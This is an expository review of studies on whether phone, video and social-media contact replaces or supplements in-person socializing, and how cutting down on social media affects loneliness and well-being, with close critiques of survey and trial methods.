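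The sociologists Yang Hu and Yue Qian looked only at contact between households, which excludes contact among people who live together. They used national surveys of people aged 60 or over, 5,148 in Britain and about 1,400 in the United States. In both countries, according to Lancaster University's *Virtual contact in pandemic prompts over 60s’ misery*, people who met family and friends from other households more often had better mental well-being, while phone or online contact was not linked to well-being. UBC's *Virtual contact in pandemic prompts over 60s’ loneliness* (2021), on the same study, adds that virtual contact did help people who had it as well as meetings. Both universities use "prompts" in their headlines, but a survey of this kind cannot show that calls made anyone miserable.

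Hu mentions poor access, unfamiliar devices and the stress of using them as possible reasons why calls help people who also have visitors but do nothing for people who have none. Baumeister and Leary's minimum would predict the opposite, that extra contact does most for those who have least. Perhaps people who also meet in person get more from calls because they can continue earlier conversations.

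Australian results from later in the pandemic complicate this. UNSW's *Face-to-face contact may still be the most important way to reduce loneliness* (2025) reports on an October 2021 survey of 1,079 adults aged 18 to 90. Among middle-aged and older people, more frequent in-person meetings and phone calls were each associated with 22% to 30% lower odds of being lonely. If 30 in 100 people would otherwise be lonely, that means about 23 to 25 in 100. Among young adults, neither was associated with loneliness. Young and middle-aged adults who talked to more people on virtual platforms tended to be less lonely.

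The surveys therefore agree fairly well that older people do better with in-person contact. Phone calls were associated with less loneliness among older Australians but not with the well-being of Hu and Qian's participants. The surveys disagree more sharply about the young. Newson and colleagues found that digital contact had an especially poor association with young people's well-being, while in Australia young people, but not older ones, were less lonely the more people they talked to online. These two surveys measured different outcomes (general well-being in the first, loneliness in the second) at different times. In the first weeks of lockdown, digital contact was mostly a reminder of cancelled plans. Eighteen months later, many young people may have found online company that suited them.

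### When the screen is the better channel

People choose the medium to fit the partner and the occasion, which an average over all contact hides. Fernández and colleagues found that a video call from home rated about 0.4 points higher than a meeting at home, while a video call in a public place rated about 0.5 points lower than a meeting there. Video calls also rated higher than meetings with close friends or relatives, but not with acquaintances. Only 38% of the video calls were with people close to the participant, against 58% of meetings, so the ordinary average understates how well video calls compare.

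Ratings of text messages improved by about half a point relative to meetings when people were complaining or in conflict, compared with everyday maintenance talk. An angry person can reread a message before sending it. Social media exchanges seemed to gain 1.3 points, but that figure rests on only about five interactions and deserves no weight. Some studies find that people prefer text for personal matters, and others that they disclose more face to face.

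Distance can change the comparison. In Elmer and colleagues' second sample, from the Netherlands, digital interactions were of higher quality than meetings, and people felt no better after meeting than after digital contact. The sample had only 22 participants, 17 of whom lived in a different country from their families. Presumably many of their calls were to parents and old friends, and many of their meetings were with people they had known for a term. In a survey of 1,869 American adults, *Interpersonal Media and Face-to-Face Communication*, Hall, Dominguez and Mihailova asked each participant about four people in their life and how they kept in touch with them. Frequent meetings went with less loneliness. So did voice calls, because callers were more satisfied with how they kept the relationship going.

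Screens let some disabled people follow conversations they could not follow in person. BYU's *Alone Together* describes a professor, Tice, who cannot hear students' questions in a classroom and so can lecture but not hold a discussion. Online, microphones and captions let Tice follow the students again. This is one professor's experience, and other disabilities make screens harder to use, but it shows that a medium that generally conveys fewer signals can convey more to a particular person. *Socializing While Alone* finds that people are less inhibited online, which may help shy people take part but also makes people readier to criticise and to leave messages unanswered.

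For people who belong to a small minority and have nobody like themselves nearby, as for a student whose friends are a flight away, the alternative to an hour online is often no contact at all. Tice, Baumeister and their colleagues find that digital contact does less for well-being than meeting in person but more than not interacting. A video call can therefore leave someone better or worse off, depending on whether they would otherwise have spent the evening alone or walked over to a friend's flat.

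## Does time spent online replace time spent with people?

Typed contact usually benefits people a little less than contact in person, so it matters whether it adds to their time together or replaces it. Americans meet in person less than they used to and spend more time on screens. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether the increase in screen time caused the decline in meeting.

### Less time together and fewer spoken words

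The best American evidence comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), in which interviewers phone people aged 15 or over and go through the previous day with them, activity by activity. People spent an average of 35 minutes a day socializing and communicating in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) goes back twenty years, when the average was 45 minutes. Among people aged 15 to 24, the average fell from an hour to 35 minutes.

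These averages include people who did not socialize at all that day. On an average day, 38% of people socialized in 2015 and 30% did in 2025. Dividing each average by that year's share gives about 108 minutes per person who socialized in 2015 and about 117 minutes in 2025. So people socialize on fewer days, but for no less time when they do. If phones are responsible, they seem to keep people from socializing at all on some days rather than shorten the time they spend together.

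The survey records only a person's main activity, so it misses a lot of the time people spend together. Dinner with friends counts as eating, and watching a film with a partner counts as television. A government shutdown also stopped the interviews for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, but that can hardly explain a two-decade decline.

Time spent with people in person has fallen most among teenagers. Jean Twenge, Brian Spitzberg and Keith Campbell (2019) pooled surveys of 8.2 million American adolescents and new college students from 1976 to 2017. College-bound school leavers in 2016 spent about an hour a day less with their peers in person than those in the late 1980s. They went to fewer parties, dated less and drove around with friends less often.

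People also talk less. Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl combined 22 studies from 2005 to 2019 in which some 2,200 people carried a device that recorded short clips of sound at random moments. They estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year. Over 14 years, that comes to 4,732 fewer words a day, or about half an hour of talk at 150 words a minute. Fortune (2026) gives the total drop as 28%, from 15,959 words a day to 12,792. The 28% fits the yearly decline, but a fall from 15,959 to 12,792 is only 20%. The lower number appears to be the average of all 22 studies, not the figure for the final year.

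The two psychologists found the decline by accident while rechecking an old result about whether women talk more than men. As Mehl explains in Rajalakshmi's *Are we talking less?* (2026), the original studies were about subjects such as breast cancer, divorce and meditation, so participants could not have adjusted their speech to fit the hypothesis. This variety is also a weakness, because the people in a 2006 study may have differed from those in a 2018 study in ways that affect how much they talk. The decline was about 452 words a year among people under 25 and about 314 among older people. Mehl thinks phones are part of the reason, but that the decline among older people suggests a broader cause, such as the disappearance of small exchanges with cashiers, neighbours and strangers giving directions. The recorders did not capture typed words, and Mehl accepts that the total number of words,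 spoken and typed, may even have risen.

### Why a shared trend does not show a cause

Any two things that change steadily over twenty years will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Over the same period, Americans also changed how they work, shop and live, and any of those changes could have reduced the time they spend together.

The timing of the decline in face-to-face time counts against social media as the original cause. The communication researcher Jeffrey Hall plotted official figures for the United States, Britain and Australia from 1995 to 2021. Face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in all three countries, and the fall began well before social media, according to the University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says* (2022). Pfeifer and Mehl likewise found a steady decline from 2005, before most people had a smartphone.

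Hall attributes the decline in time with people to work and commuting. People who work longer hours spend more of their leisure alone, and when the pandemic spared many of them the commute, they used the time to work. This explanation fits adults better than teenagers. Twenge, Spitzberg and Campbell found that adolescents' paid work had declined and their homework had hardly changed, so they had time to meet but didn't use it. The early start of the decline in time with people also doesn't rule out phones as a later cause. Longer working hours could have started it and smartphones continued it, and the national averages would look much the same. Researchers have to look at individuals to separate these causes.

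### The first households online

The first well-known test, Kraut and colleagues' *Internet paradox* (1998), followed 169 people in 73 Pennsylvania households through their first one or two years online. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with the family they lived with, have smaller social circles, and become more depressed and lonely. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet mainly to communicate.

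The effects were small, and *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports that the harms had largely faded when the team returned to 208 of the participants three years after the first study. Only a link with stress remained, according to *Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide*. In a second sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, internet use generally went with more social involvement, although introverts and people with little support did worse. One plausible reason for the change is that few of a family's friends were online in 1995, so people spent their time on the internet with strangers. A few years later, many of those friends were online too.

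The political scientist Norman Nie continued to argue that time online displaces time with people. In *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008) concluded from time diaries that time online mostly competes with time in company, though the effect depends on where and when people go online. Stanford GSB (2002) reported that internet use at home sharply reduced time with friends and family, while use at work did not. This is what we would expect if internet use reduces social contact by taking up time, since people at work are usually away from their families.

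Markoff's *Internet Use Said to Cut Into TV Viewing and Socializing* (2004) covers a later survey, in which the average user spent three hours a day online. Nie told Markoff that time is "hydraulic", meaning that more time on one activity leaves less for others. ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time* reports that the average user spent 70 minutes less a day with family and about 30 minutes less watching television, or roughly 23 minutes less family time and 10 minutes less television for every hour online.

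Time online must come from other activities, and the diaries help show which ones. But they show the same trade-off when people go online because they are already alone. Someone whose partner is travelling might spend the evening online, and the diary would record more internet use and less time together even though the trip caused both. In the 2004 survey, more than half of online time went on e-mail, messages and chat, so part of what looked like withdrawal from people was contact with them.

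Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter's stimulation hypothesis centres on online contact with existing friends. They surveyed 1,210 Dutch teenagers in 2007 and found that those who used instant messaging more, mostly with existing friends, also spent more time with those friends and had better friendships. Using public chatrooms, where teenagers more often met strangers, was not linked to these benefits. This fits the distinction in *Social media use and social connectedness among adolescents in the United Kingdom* between two kinds of displacement, in which screens use up time or weak ties replace strong ones. Messaging existing friends largely avoids the second. Because the survey took place at a single time, it cannot show whether messaging led to meetings or whether teenagers with busy social lives had more people to message.

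### Following the same people over time

In 2018, Hall, Kearney and Xing published two tests that did follow people over time. The first used a national study of 2,774 Americans who had been schoolchildren in the 1980s and were approaching forty. The second apparently used the same 116 people as Hall's study of energy, who also reported their social media use over those five days.

In the first test, people who had adopted social media by 2009 had less direct contact with others in 2011, as displacement predicts. But adoption had no relation to contact in 2009 or 2010, and Hall's team thought the 2011 result was probably a fluke of a large sample. They may be right, but if displacement happens slowly, as friends get out of the habit of calling, it would show up only after two years.

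The second test looked at effects over hours instead of years. Scrolling at one point in the day did not predict less face-to-face contact later on, or less contact with close friends and family. The test covered only browsing, because the researchers deliberately left out chatting on social media. Browsing was followed by lower well-being only when the person had been alone. The University of Kansas' *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact* (2018) claims too much in its title. A test over five days and a test over two or three years could both miss an effect that takes a month to build, and the researchers call the right time scale the critical open question.

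In a German study, Dienlin, Masur and Trepte's *Reinforcement or Displacement?* (2017), a representative sample of people reported how they communicated at two points six months apart. Those who communicated more on social network sites at the first point had more face-to-face contact at the second, after allowing for how often they were already meeting people, and also sent more instant messages. Neither online nor offline contact changed how lonely they were. *Are Smartphones Enhancing or Displacing Face-to-Face Communication With Close Ties?*, a study of adults with 461 participants in its second round, also found that using the phone to communicate predicted more time face to face.

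Hall (2024), in *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being*, cites an eight-year study of Norwegian children and adolescents in which social media use predicted more time with friends offline. Among Dutch adults, using more social media over time did not reduce time spent talking to people close to them. In the American survey reported in *Disconnection More Problematic for Adolescent Self Esteem than Heavy Social Media Use*, teenagers' use of new media did not substantially displace time with family and friends.

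These results agree too closely to be chance, but they don't establish that online contact leads people to spend more time together. Someone who joins a choir, for example, can first have online contact with its members and later share meals with them, without the online contact causing the meals. The studies do make it unlikely that communicating online greatly reduces the time people spend together on average.

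The best evidence for displacement comes from comparing each person with themselves on different days. In Verduyn and colleagues' *When do smartphones displace face-to-face interactions and what to do about it?* (2021), 109 people reported on their communication every day for 15 days. On days when they communicated more than usual by smartphone, they talked less face to face. But people who generally communicated more by smartphone did not talk less face to face than others.

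A daily trade-off can cancel out over a month if someone messages a lot on Tuesday, when friends are busy, and sees them on Saturday. Spending an evening alone could also be the reason for the messages rather than the result, which is how Hall interprets similar findings.

### Displacing attention instead of hours

Time diaries don't record whether two people at the same table are listening to each other. Kushlev, Dwyer and Dunn argue from field experiments and experience sampling that smartphones reduce the benefits of company in two ways. Phones distract people from the friends and family they are with, and they replace casual exchanges, as when someone checks a map instead of asking a stranger for directions. Mehl suspects that conversations of this second kind have disappeared. They last only seconds, so they barely register in surveys of how people spend their day.

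*Social Media Use and the Quality of Family Relationships* argues that, for people who live together, what a parent or child looks at matters less than whether it takes time and attention from the rest of the family. Hall cites research in which young adults who used social media among close friends and family reported lower well-being than when they used it alone. But he also cites an observational study in which people waiting together for a class mostly did not notice when someone used a phone, so how much attention a phone takes depends on what it interrupts.

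### Where a freed hour goes

In *Where Does the Time Go?*, Hall, Johnson and Ross studied what people do when they stop using social media. They randomly assigned daily users to carry on as usual or to give up Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Snapchat for one, two, three or four weeks. Each evening for 28 days, participants recorded how they had divided their 16 waking hours among 19 activities. On days when they could use social media, they spent an average of 72 minutes on it.

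The first column of numbers below compares days without social media with days of normal use. The changes add up to 74 minutes, about the time that giving up social media should free. The last column scales the changes to a single hour.

| Activity | Change in minutes a day | Minutes from each freed hour |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | +34 | +28 |
| Child and family care | +19 | +15 |
| Other screens (internet, television, games) | +14 | +11 |
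| Cooking and cleaning | +11 | +9 |
| Sleep during the diary's 16 hours | +9 | +7 |
| Driving and commuting | +6 | +5 |
| Shopping, exercise, garden and other | +9 | +7 |
| Socializing with close friends and family | −5 | −4 |
| Socializing at work or school | −7 | −6 |
| Studying, church and meals | −16 | −13 |

None of the freed hour went into socializing, which fell slightly. Work took nearly half of it, and other screens took about 11 minutes, mostly for browsing the internet. Child care took a quarter of an hour, which could count as time with people, since a small child is company. Time with close friends and family was more strongly associated with a better day than any other activity, while work and sleep were associated with a worse one. Hall and colleagues conclude that social media mostly displaces things people would rather avoid.

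The time budget is rough. The manuscript's table lists 108 minutes of churchgoing a day, and its entries total about 17.5 hours, although the diary allowed only 16. The analysis included only 135 of the 232 people who enrolled, partly because the team removed 31 who had not stayed off social media and who may have been the heaviest users.

In a stricter comparison, the team looked at 69 people who spent part of the month on social media and part of it off. Only two differences remained. Without social media, they worked 132 minutes a day instead of 100 and browsed the internet for 33 minutes instead of 27. The extra child care in the table may therefore partly reflect which participants were parents.

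The figure for close friends and family is also uncertain. Its margin of error would be about 8 minutes either way if every diary were independent, and it is actually wider because diaries from the same person resemble each other. People could therefore have gained a little time with friends, but not a lot, at least in this group. At Nie's rate of 23 minutes an hour, giving up 72 minutes online would have added about 28 minutes with other people.

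Between 2015 and 2025, Americans' leisure time on games and computers, including social media, rose by 12 minutes a day, while time spent socializing fell by 6 minutes. The extra screen time would account for about 5 of those 6 minutes at Nie's rate, but none at the rate Hall, Johnson and Ross found.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people gain a little time with others when they leave social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and found that they spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. Hall's 2024 review cites studies in which people who left one platform moved to others, and some in which people had less contact with acquaintances, or made fewer calls and sent fewer texts, while they stayed off. *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* reports an experiment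 that blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones and logged their use of other apps, so it didn't rely on their memories. But such a log shows only that someone put the phone down, not whether they then saw anyone.

Hall and Liu (2022) review this research in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*. They find very little direct or causal evidence that social media takes time away from seeing people in person, and conclude that it most likely displaces other media. Hall reports that between 2018 and 2023 about 45 minutes of entertainment a day shifted from television sets to mobile devices, often through social media.

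Yet people who stop using an app do not necessarily go back to what they gave up when they started. Someone who joined Facebook in 2009 may have let a weekly card game lapse. Leaving Facebook for a month in 2017 would not bring the game back if the other players had since found other things to do.

### When everyone's friends withdraw together

The lapsed card game shows how all these studies could miss an effect that reaches users and non-users alike. In a hypothetical school, smartphones reduce how often pupils meet friends outside class from five times a week to three, a 40% drop, because parties and afternoons in the park become rarer for everybody. The few pupils without phones meet friends as rarely as heavy users do, because the friends they would have met are at home. A survey of the school would therefore find no link between phone use and meetings. An experiment that took phones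 away from one pupil in ten would find no effect either, since most of their friends would still be at home.

Twenge, Spitzberg and Campbell found a version of this pattern. Teenagers who used social media more also saw their friends more, while teenagers as a whole saw their friends less as social media spread. They concluded that displacement occurs between generations and not between individuals. Twenge's *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* (2020) mentions that in many studies, teenagers who use no digital media are slightly worse off than those who use it for about an hour a day. Twenge takes this to mean that heavy use is the problem, but the same result would also be expected if teenagers without phones missed invitations.

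Groups could also amplify small changes. If phones make each of ten friends slightly less likely to come out on a Friday, the evening becomes less appealing, and some stay home for that reason alone. Attendance can then fall by much more than the direct effect of the phones. Group effects can also arise when online contact leads to more time together. A group chat that makes parties easier to arrange also benefits a guest who isn't in the chat, and a comparison of individuals would miss that benefit too.

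The pattern Twenge and colleagues found would also appear if phones had no effect. If parents had become more cautious about letting teenagers go out, for example, every teenager would meet friends less, but sociable teenagers would still use social media more than less sociable ones. The group argument explains why studies of individuals might miss displacement, but it is not evidence that displacement happened. It also makes the claim hard to refute, because no null result from individuals can count against it.

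Testing this argument requires comparing whole groups. Hall's review includes one study that did this, across 72 countries from 2008 to 2019. It used Facebook's own figures for the share of 13- to 34-year-olds who were active users, and survey answers from nearly a million people. Young people's well-being did not decline in countries where Facebook spread faster. But the study measured how people felt, not how often they met, and by 2019 Facebook was no longer the main app for teenagers in many of those countries.

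An experiment would need to take phones or apps from whole friendship groups or schools and count how often the members then met. School phone bans come close to this, but only during the school day. Hall noted in 2024 that researchers had hardly studied their effects on pupils.

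## Does social media use make people lonelier?

Social media could make people lonelier without reducing the time they spend with friends, for example by showing them photographs of a party they weren't invited to. Researchers therefore have to measure loneliness as well as time with friends. Some follow the same people for years, while others get a random group of users to cut down and compare them with users who don't.

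### Following the same people for years

James Roberts, Phil Young and Meredith David of Baylor University analysed yearly surveys of 6,965 Dutch adults from 2014 to 2022. Participants, aged about 50 on average at the start, estimated how many hours a week they spent browsing social media and how many they spent posting, liking and commenting. They also answered six questions about loneliness, such as whether they felt a sense of emptiness and had people to rely on. Dolan (2025) reports in *Social media may be trapping us in a cycle of loneliness* that loneliness rose more among people who browsed more at the start, and also among people who posted and commented more. Lonelier people also went on to use social media more. In Baylor University's *Social Media's Double-Edged Sword* (2025), Roberts describes a feedback loop in which lonely people turn to social media for relief and may end up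 lonelier.

The university's announcement gives the direction of these links but not their size. A study of nearly 7,000 people over nine years can detect links too weak for anyone to notice in their own life, so a statistically significant result may not be important.

Roberts told Dolan that displacement may be the simplest explanation, since most people use social media alone. But Dolan doesn't mention any measurement of time with other people, and the study of Dutch adults in Hall's review found no drop in conversation with people close to them. Something else, such as a divorce, could increase both browsing and loneliness. The last three years of surveys were also during the pandemic, when people who lived alone had reason to go online more and to feel lonelier.

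*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* reports the opposite pattern in another Dutch panel, which surveyed 1,923 people aged 55 to 98 four times between 2011 and 2022. The statistical model separates each person's usual level from changes around it, so someone who is always lonely and always online does not count as evidence that one causes the other. When people used the internet socially more than was usual for them, they were slightly less lonely at the next round, three or four years later (a standardised effect of −0.07). Loneliness did not predict later use. The stimulation hypothesis attributes this kind of benefit to extra contact, but changes in the number of people that participants were regularly in touch with did not account for it.

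Both results could be right. The people in the later-life panel were older, and "social internet use" usually includes email and video calls with relatives, while an hour on social media may be spent watching strangers. The methods also differ. Roberts's result, as Dolan describes it, comes from comparing heavier users with lighter users, who may differ in many other ways.

Evidence on younger people is mostly correlational. *Exploring the relationship between social media use and loneliness in adolescents* combines 67 studies with 81,344 participants. The average correlation with loneliness is 0.16 for social media use, but only 0.07 for time spent on social media. If the SD of loneliness on the UCLA scale is 10, a person who spends one SD more time than average on social media would be expected to score about 0.7 points above average.

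The correlation rises to 0.29 for problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control. Researchers usually define this partly by whether people go online to escape their troubles and feel low when they stop, so questionnaires about it partly measure unhappiness. Results also vary between studies far more than chance would explain, so any single average is a rough guide.

### Active and passive use

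Many researchers hoped to explain the conflicting results by separating active use, such as posting, commenting and messaging, from passive use, or scrolling without responding. Active use can start a conversation, while scrolling reminds people of their friends, much like the photographs in the original idea of social snacking, and shows them what those friends are doing without them.

Some evidence supports the distinction between active and passive use. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* links talking with close friends online to improvements in social support and depression, but finds no such benefit from other uses. University of Greenwich's *Is social media associated with increasing loneliness in young adults* reports a survey of 1,632 British people with an average age of 26. Those who used Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were not especially lonely, but those who used YouTube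 and Reddit, where people mostly watch and read, were lonelier than average. Users of some dating apps were also lonelier than average, but using a dating app is not purely passive, and lonely people have an obvious reason to install one.

Other results count against the idea that passive use is more closely linked to loneliness than active use. In the nine-year Dutch panel, active use had the stronger link with growing loneliness, according to Public Health Post. Its article *The Social Media Paradox* suggests that people who post and get little response feel rejected. But when große Deters and Mehl asked students to post more for a week, the students became less lonely whether or not many friends responded. In the combined studies of young people, the correlation with loneliness was 0.23 for passive use and 0.02 for active use. This is weak support for the idea, because only three studies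 measured passive use and five measured active use, and the margin of error for passive use runs from −0.06 to 0.48.

The categories are probably too broad. Roberts's participants counted likes, comments and posts together, so an hour of arguing with strangers was treated the same as an hour of congratulating a niece. The findings about close friends suggest that who the user is in contact with may matter more than whether the user types anything. However, private messages seem the better way to reach a close friend, yet research on Facebook has linked only public exchanges to later falls in loneliness.

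### Reconnecting or withdrawing

Nowland, Necka and Cacioppo (2018) argue in *Loneliness and Social Internet Use* that the displacement and stimulation hypotheses can both be true, depending on what people go online for. The internet reduces loneliness when people use it as a "way-station" to seeing old friends or making new ones, and increases loneliness when they use it to escape the "social pain" of dealing with others.

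Loneliness in turn affects how people use the internet. People who have been lonely for a long time watch for signs of rejection, enjoy company less and pay less attention to the person they are talking to. Online, they can stay anonymous, feel more in control and raise subjects they would avoid in person, so they tend to prefer talking there, to read other people's posts without joining in, and to make friends they never meet. The people with the most to gain from reconnecting are therefore the most likely to use the internet in ways that don't help them reconnect.

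The three psychologists support this with studies of how online friendships develop. Friendships that start online and move into everyday life become about as good as those that start in person, but friendships that stay online are less close. Motives seem to matter too. In one study the psychologists cite, people who used Facebook to make new friends became less lonely over time, and those who used it to make up for poor social skills became lonelier.

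The pattern also changes with age. Children mostly message friends they already have, and their use has no consistent link with loneliness. Older teenagers and young adults talk to more strangers, and in studies of this group, more time online often goes with more loneliness. Older adults tend to be less lonely when they use the internet to communicate, perhaps because their loneliness comes more often from having few people around. The later-life Dutch panel fits this account, but the 2021 Australian survey does not, because talking to more people online went with less loneliness among the young but not among the old.

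Nowland and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from surveys taken at a single time, which can't show whether scrolling without interacting causes loneliness or results from it. They also note that researchers rarely separate people who have been lonely for years from those who are briefly lonely. Someone who has just moved to a new city may go online to find a running club, but someone who has been lonely for a decade may do so to avoid meeting people.

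The theory can also explain almost any result after the fact. If people who use social media more are less lonely, they must have been using it to reconnect, and if they are lonelier, they must have been using it to withdraw. A fair test would record why people go online before measuring whether they become lonelier. The theory also predicts that giving up social media should help people who use it to withdraw and hurt people who use it to meet others, so a trial that includes both groups could find almost no average effect.

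### What happens when people cut down

Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018), in *No More FOMO*, monitored 143 students at the University of Pennsylvania for a week, then randomly assigned some of them to limit their social media use to ten minutes a day on each platform for three weeks. According to Reed's (2023) summary, the students in that group became less lonely and less depressed.

In Medical Xpress' *Social media use increases depression and loneliness* (2018), Hunt suggests that people who cut down have less opportunity to compare themselves with others, and more time for things that make them feel better about their lives. Only the second explanation involves displacement, and social media could be displacing sport or sleep as easily as time with people. The trial was also small, with about 70 students in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of roughly a third to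 a half of a standard deviation. When the true effect is smaller than that, trials of this size reach statistical significance when they happen to overestimate it, so the first striking result is often too large.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) ran a trial in which people who gave up Facebook reported spending more time with friends and family. The 1,661 participants were American adults who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to close their accounts for four weeks for less than $102. The researchers paid a random 580 of them $102 to do so before the congressional elections of November 2018. The accounts were closed on 90% of the team's regular checks. Fewer than 2% of participants failed to finish the trial.

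Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they had spent more or less time than usual on other activities, so the trial did not measure how many of those minutes went to friends. Ratings for time with friends and family rose by 0.14 points (0.16 SD), similar to the rise for watching television alone (0.17 SD) and smaller than the rise for other solitary activities offline (0.25 SD). People went out to dinner, got together with friends and saw their parents a little more often, but they did not report seeing more friends in person during the last week of the trial.

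Overall well-being improved by 0.09 SD. The largest improvements were in life satisfaction (0.12), anxiety (0.10), depression (0.09) and happiness (0.08). The team also measured loneliness, but it was not among those four, so any improvement in it was probably smaller or less certain.

Giving up Facebook helped people who mostly scrolled no more than people who mostly interacted, which is further evidence against a sharp line between passive and active use. It improved well-being more among people who had less contact offline and were less happy to begin with, the opposite of what one would expect if Facebook were a lifeline for isolated people. However, the team found this by testing 78 combinations of outcomes and personal characteristics, where some patterns will appear by chance. Some people also fared badly despite the average gain. One participant, a self-described introvert who spent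 a lot of time alone, felt cut off from people they liked.

The same data show how surveys can mislead. Before the trial, heavier Facebook users had worse well-being than lighter users. The gap was about 0.23 SD for the amount of use that the trial removed, more than twice the 0.09 SD improvement when people stopped. If unhappy people use Facebook more, that would explain much of the difference.

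### Five more weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Two members of that team then led a much larger experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and text.

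An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to the 52.4th. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. None of the three questions behind the index was about loneliness.

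About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones altogether, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. People who left Instagram saved 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps. The participants in 2018 had instead reported using other social media less. They may have misremembered, or habits may have changed in two years, but the tracked figures are much more reliable.

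The Instagram users felt slightly better without gaining any time away from their phones, so displacement of time with friends is unlikely to explain the improvement. A more likely explanation is the difference between what they saw on Instagram and what they saw elsewhere. The Facebook users could have spent some of their nine minutes with people, but in the autumn of 2020 many had fewer chances to meet than usual.

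Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual survey methods to their own data, including ones that follow the same people over time. The estimates were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. The two Dutch panels used similar methods to look for effects that may be just as small, so their disagreement is not surprising.

### Blocking the internet on phones

Social media is only part of what people do on their phones. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, used an app to block all internet access on participants' phones for two weeks. Participants could still make calls, send text messages and use computers. The 467 participants were American and Canadian iPhone users with an average age of 32. Half started the block at once and half waited two weeks, then the groups swapped. In the group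 that started at once, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day.

The effects look much larger than those of giving up Facebook. Well-being rose by 0.46 SDs in the group that started at once and did not change significantly in the group that waited. But Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the SD of individual changes instead of the SD of people's scores, which makes the effect look bigger because a person's scores two weeks apart are similar. On the well-being scale, which runs from 1 to 7, the first group rose from 4.65 to 5.05 and the waiting group from 4.45 to 4.54. The first group's extra gain of 0.31 points is about 0.27 SDs of people's scores. That is still three times the effect of giving up Facebook in 2018, but less than the five times given in the published comparison.

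Participants also reported feeling more socially connected, by 0.29 on the same generous measure, or roughly 0.2 ordinary SDs. This was the trial's closest measure to loneliness. They reported more "time in the offline world" (0.70), but this score combined socializing in person with exercise, time in nature, hobbies and reading. As in the Facebook trial, people said only whether they had done more or less of these than usual. Time spent on calls, messages and video chats hardly changed.

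The researchers measured changes in connection and time use by comparing each person before and after the block, without subtracting any change in the waiting group. Some of the increase could therefore have happened without the block, or reflect what participants hoped to find. In their statistical analysis, more offline time and stronger connection accounted for part of the gain in well-being, but this is only a correlation. People with a strong fear of missing out gained the most, which fits the idea that phones harm well-being partly by showing people what their friends are doing without them.

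Of the 467 participants who agreed to the block, 266 switched it on and only 119 kept it on for at least ten of the 14 days. Well-being improved by 0.45 among everyone who finished the surveys and by 0.50 among those who kept to the block. Cutting down may help almost as much as stopping, or people may have felt better partly because they had joined a study about using their phones less.

### Is the average effect different from zero?

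Allcott and Gentzkow's team compared the 2020 results with seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. In those trials, giving up social media improved mood or well-being by an average of 0.11 SD, with more weight given to the more precise trials. Individual results ranged from 0.02 SD (151 people) to 0.47 SD (140 people). Trials that small have a margin of error of about a third of an SD either way, so both results are compatible with a true effect of 0.2 SD.

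Whether the average differs from zero depends partly on which trials are included. The comparison left out another 26 related experiments that did not meet its criteria. Hunt's trial is not among the seven, presumably because its students cut down on social media instead of stopping. Adding very short trials could lower the average, since a day without Instagram may bring more irritation than relief. Adding small trials could raise it if researchers were more likely to publish the ones that found an effect.

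The Instagram result was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.016, meaning a 1.6% chance of a difference at least that large if there were no effect). But the team had tested 61 outcomes, mostly political, and after adjusting for the number of tests, the result no longer met the standard they had set in advance. Someone interested only in mood could reasonably use the unadjusted figure, while someone looking for any effect of Instagram should use the adjusted one. The Facebook result met the standard both before and after the adjustment.

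Researchers can dispute the importance of a result even when it is clearly above zero. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier* makes a similar point about surveys, where researchers often find links of the same size but disagree about what they mean. An improvement of 0.06 SD is too small for most users to notice, but it could still matter across a whole population, especially if a minority of users, such as young women on Instagram, account for much of it.

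### What the trials can and cannot show

Participants know whether they have given up an app, so their expectations can affect their answers. In the 2018 trial, 62% of participants either thought the researchers had no agenda or weren't sure, and the effects were similar among those who thought the aim was to make Facebook look bad. The 2020 trial reduced the problem further by having both groups leave the platform for at least a week. Castelo's team compared the block with waiting, which doesn't control for participants' hopes that the block would help, and 83% of participants were already keen to use their phones less.

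Expectations should affect people's answers less when they report how they feel at the moment than when they sum up a month. In 2018, mood reported by text message did not improve significantly, with estimates of 0.01 to 0.06 SD. In the phone-blocking trial, average mood reported by text message was 6.62 out of 10 in the blocked group and 6.02 in the waiting group, so the effect there was not only due to how people remembered the fortnight.

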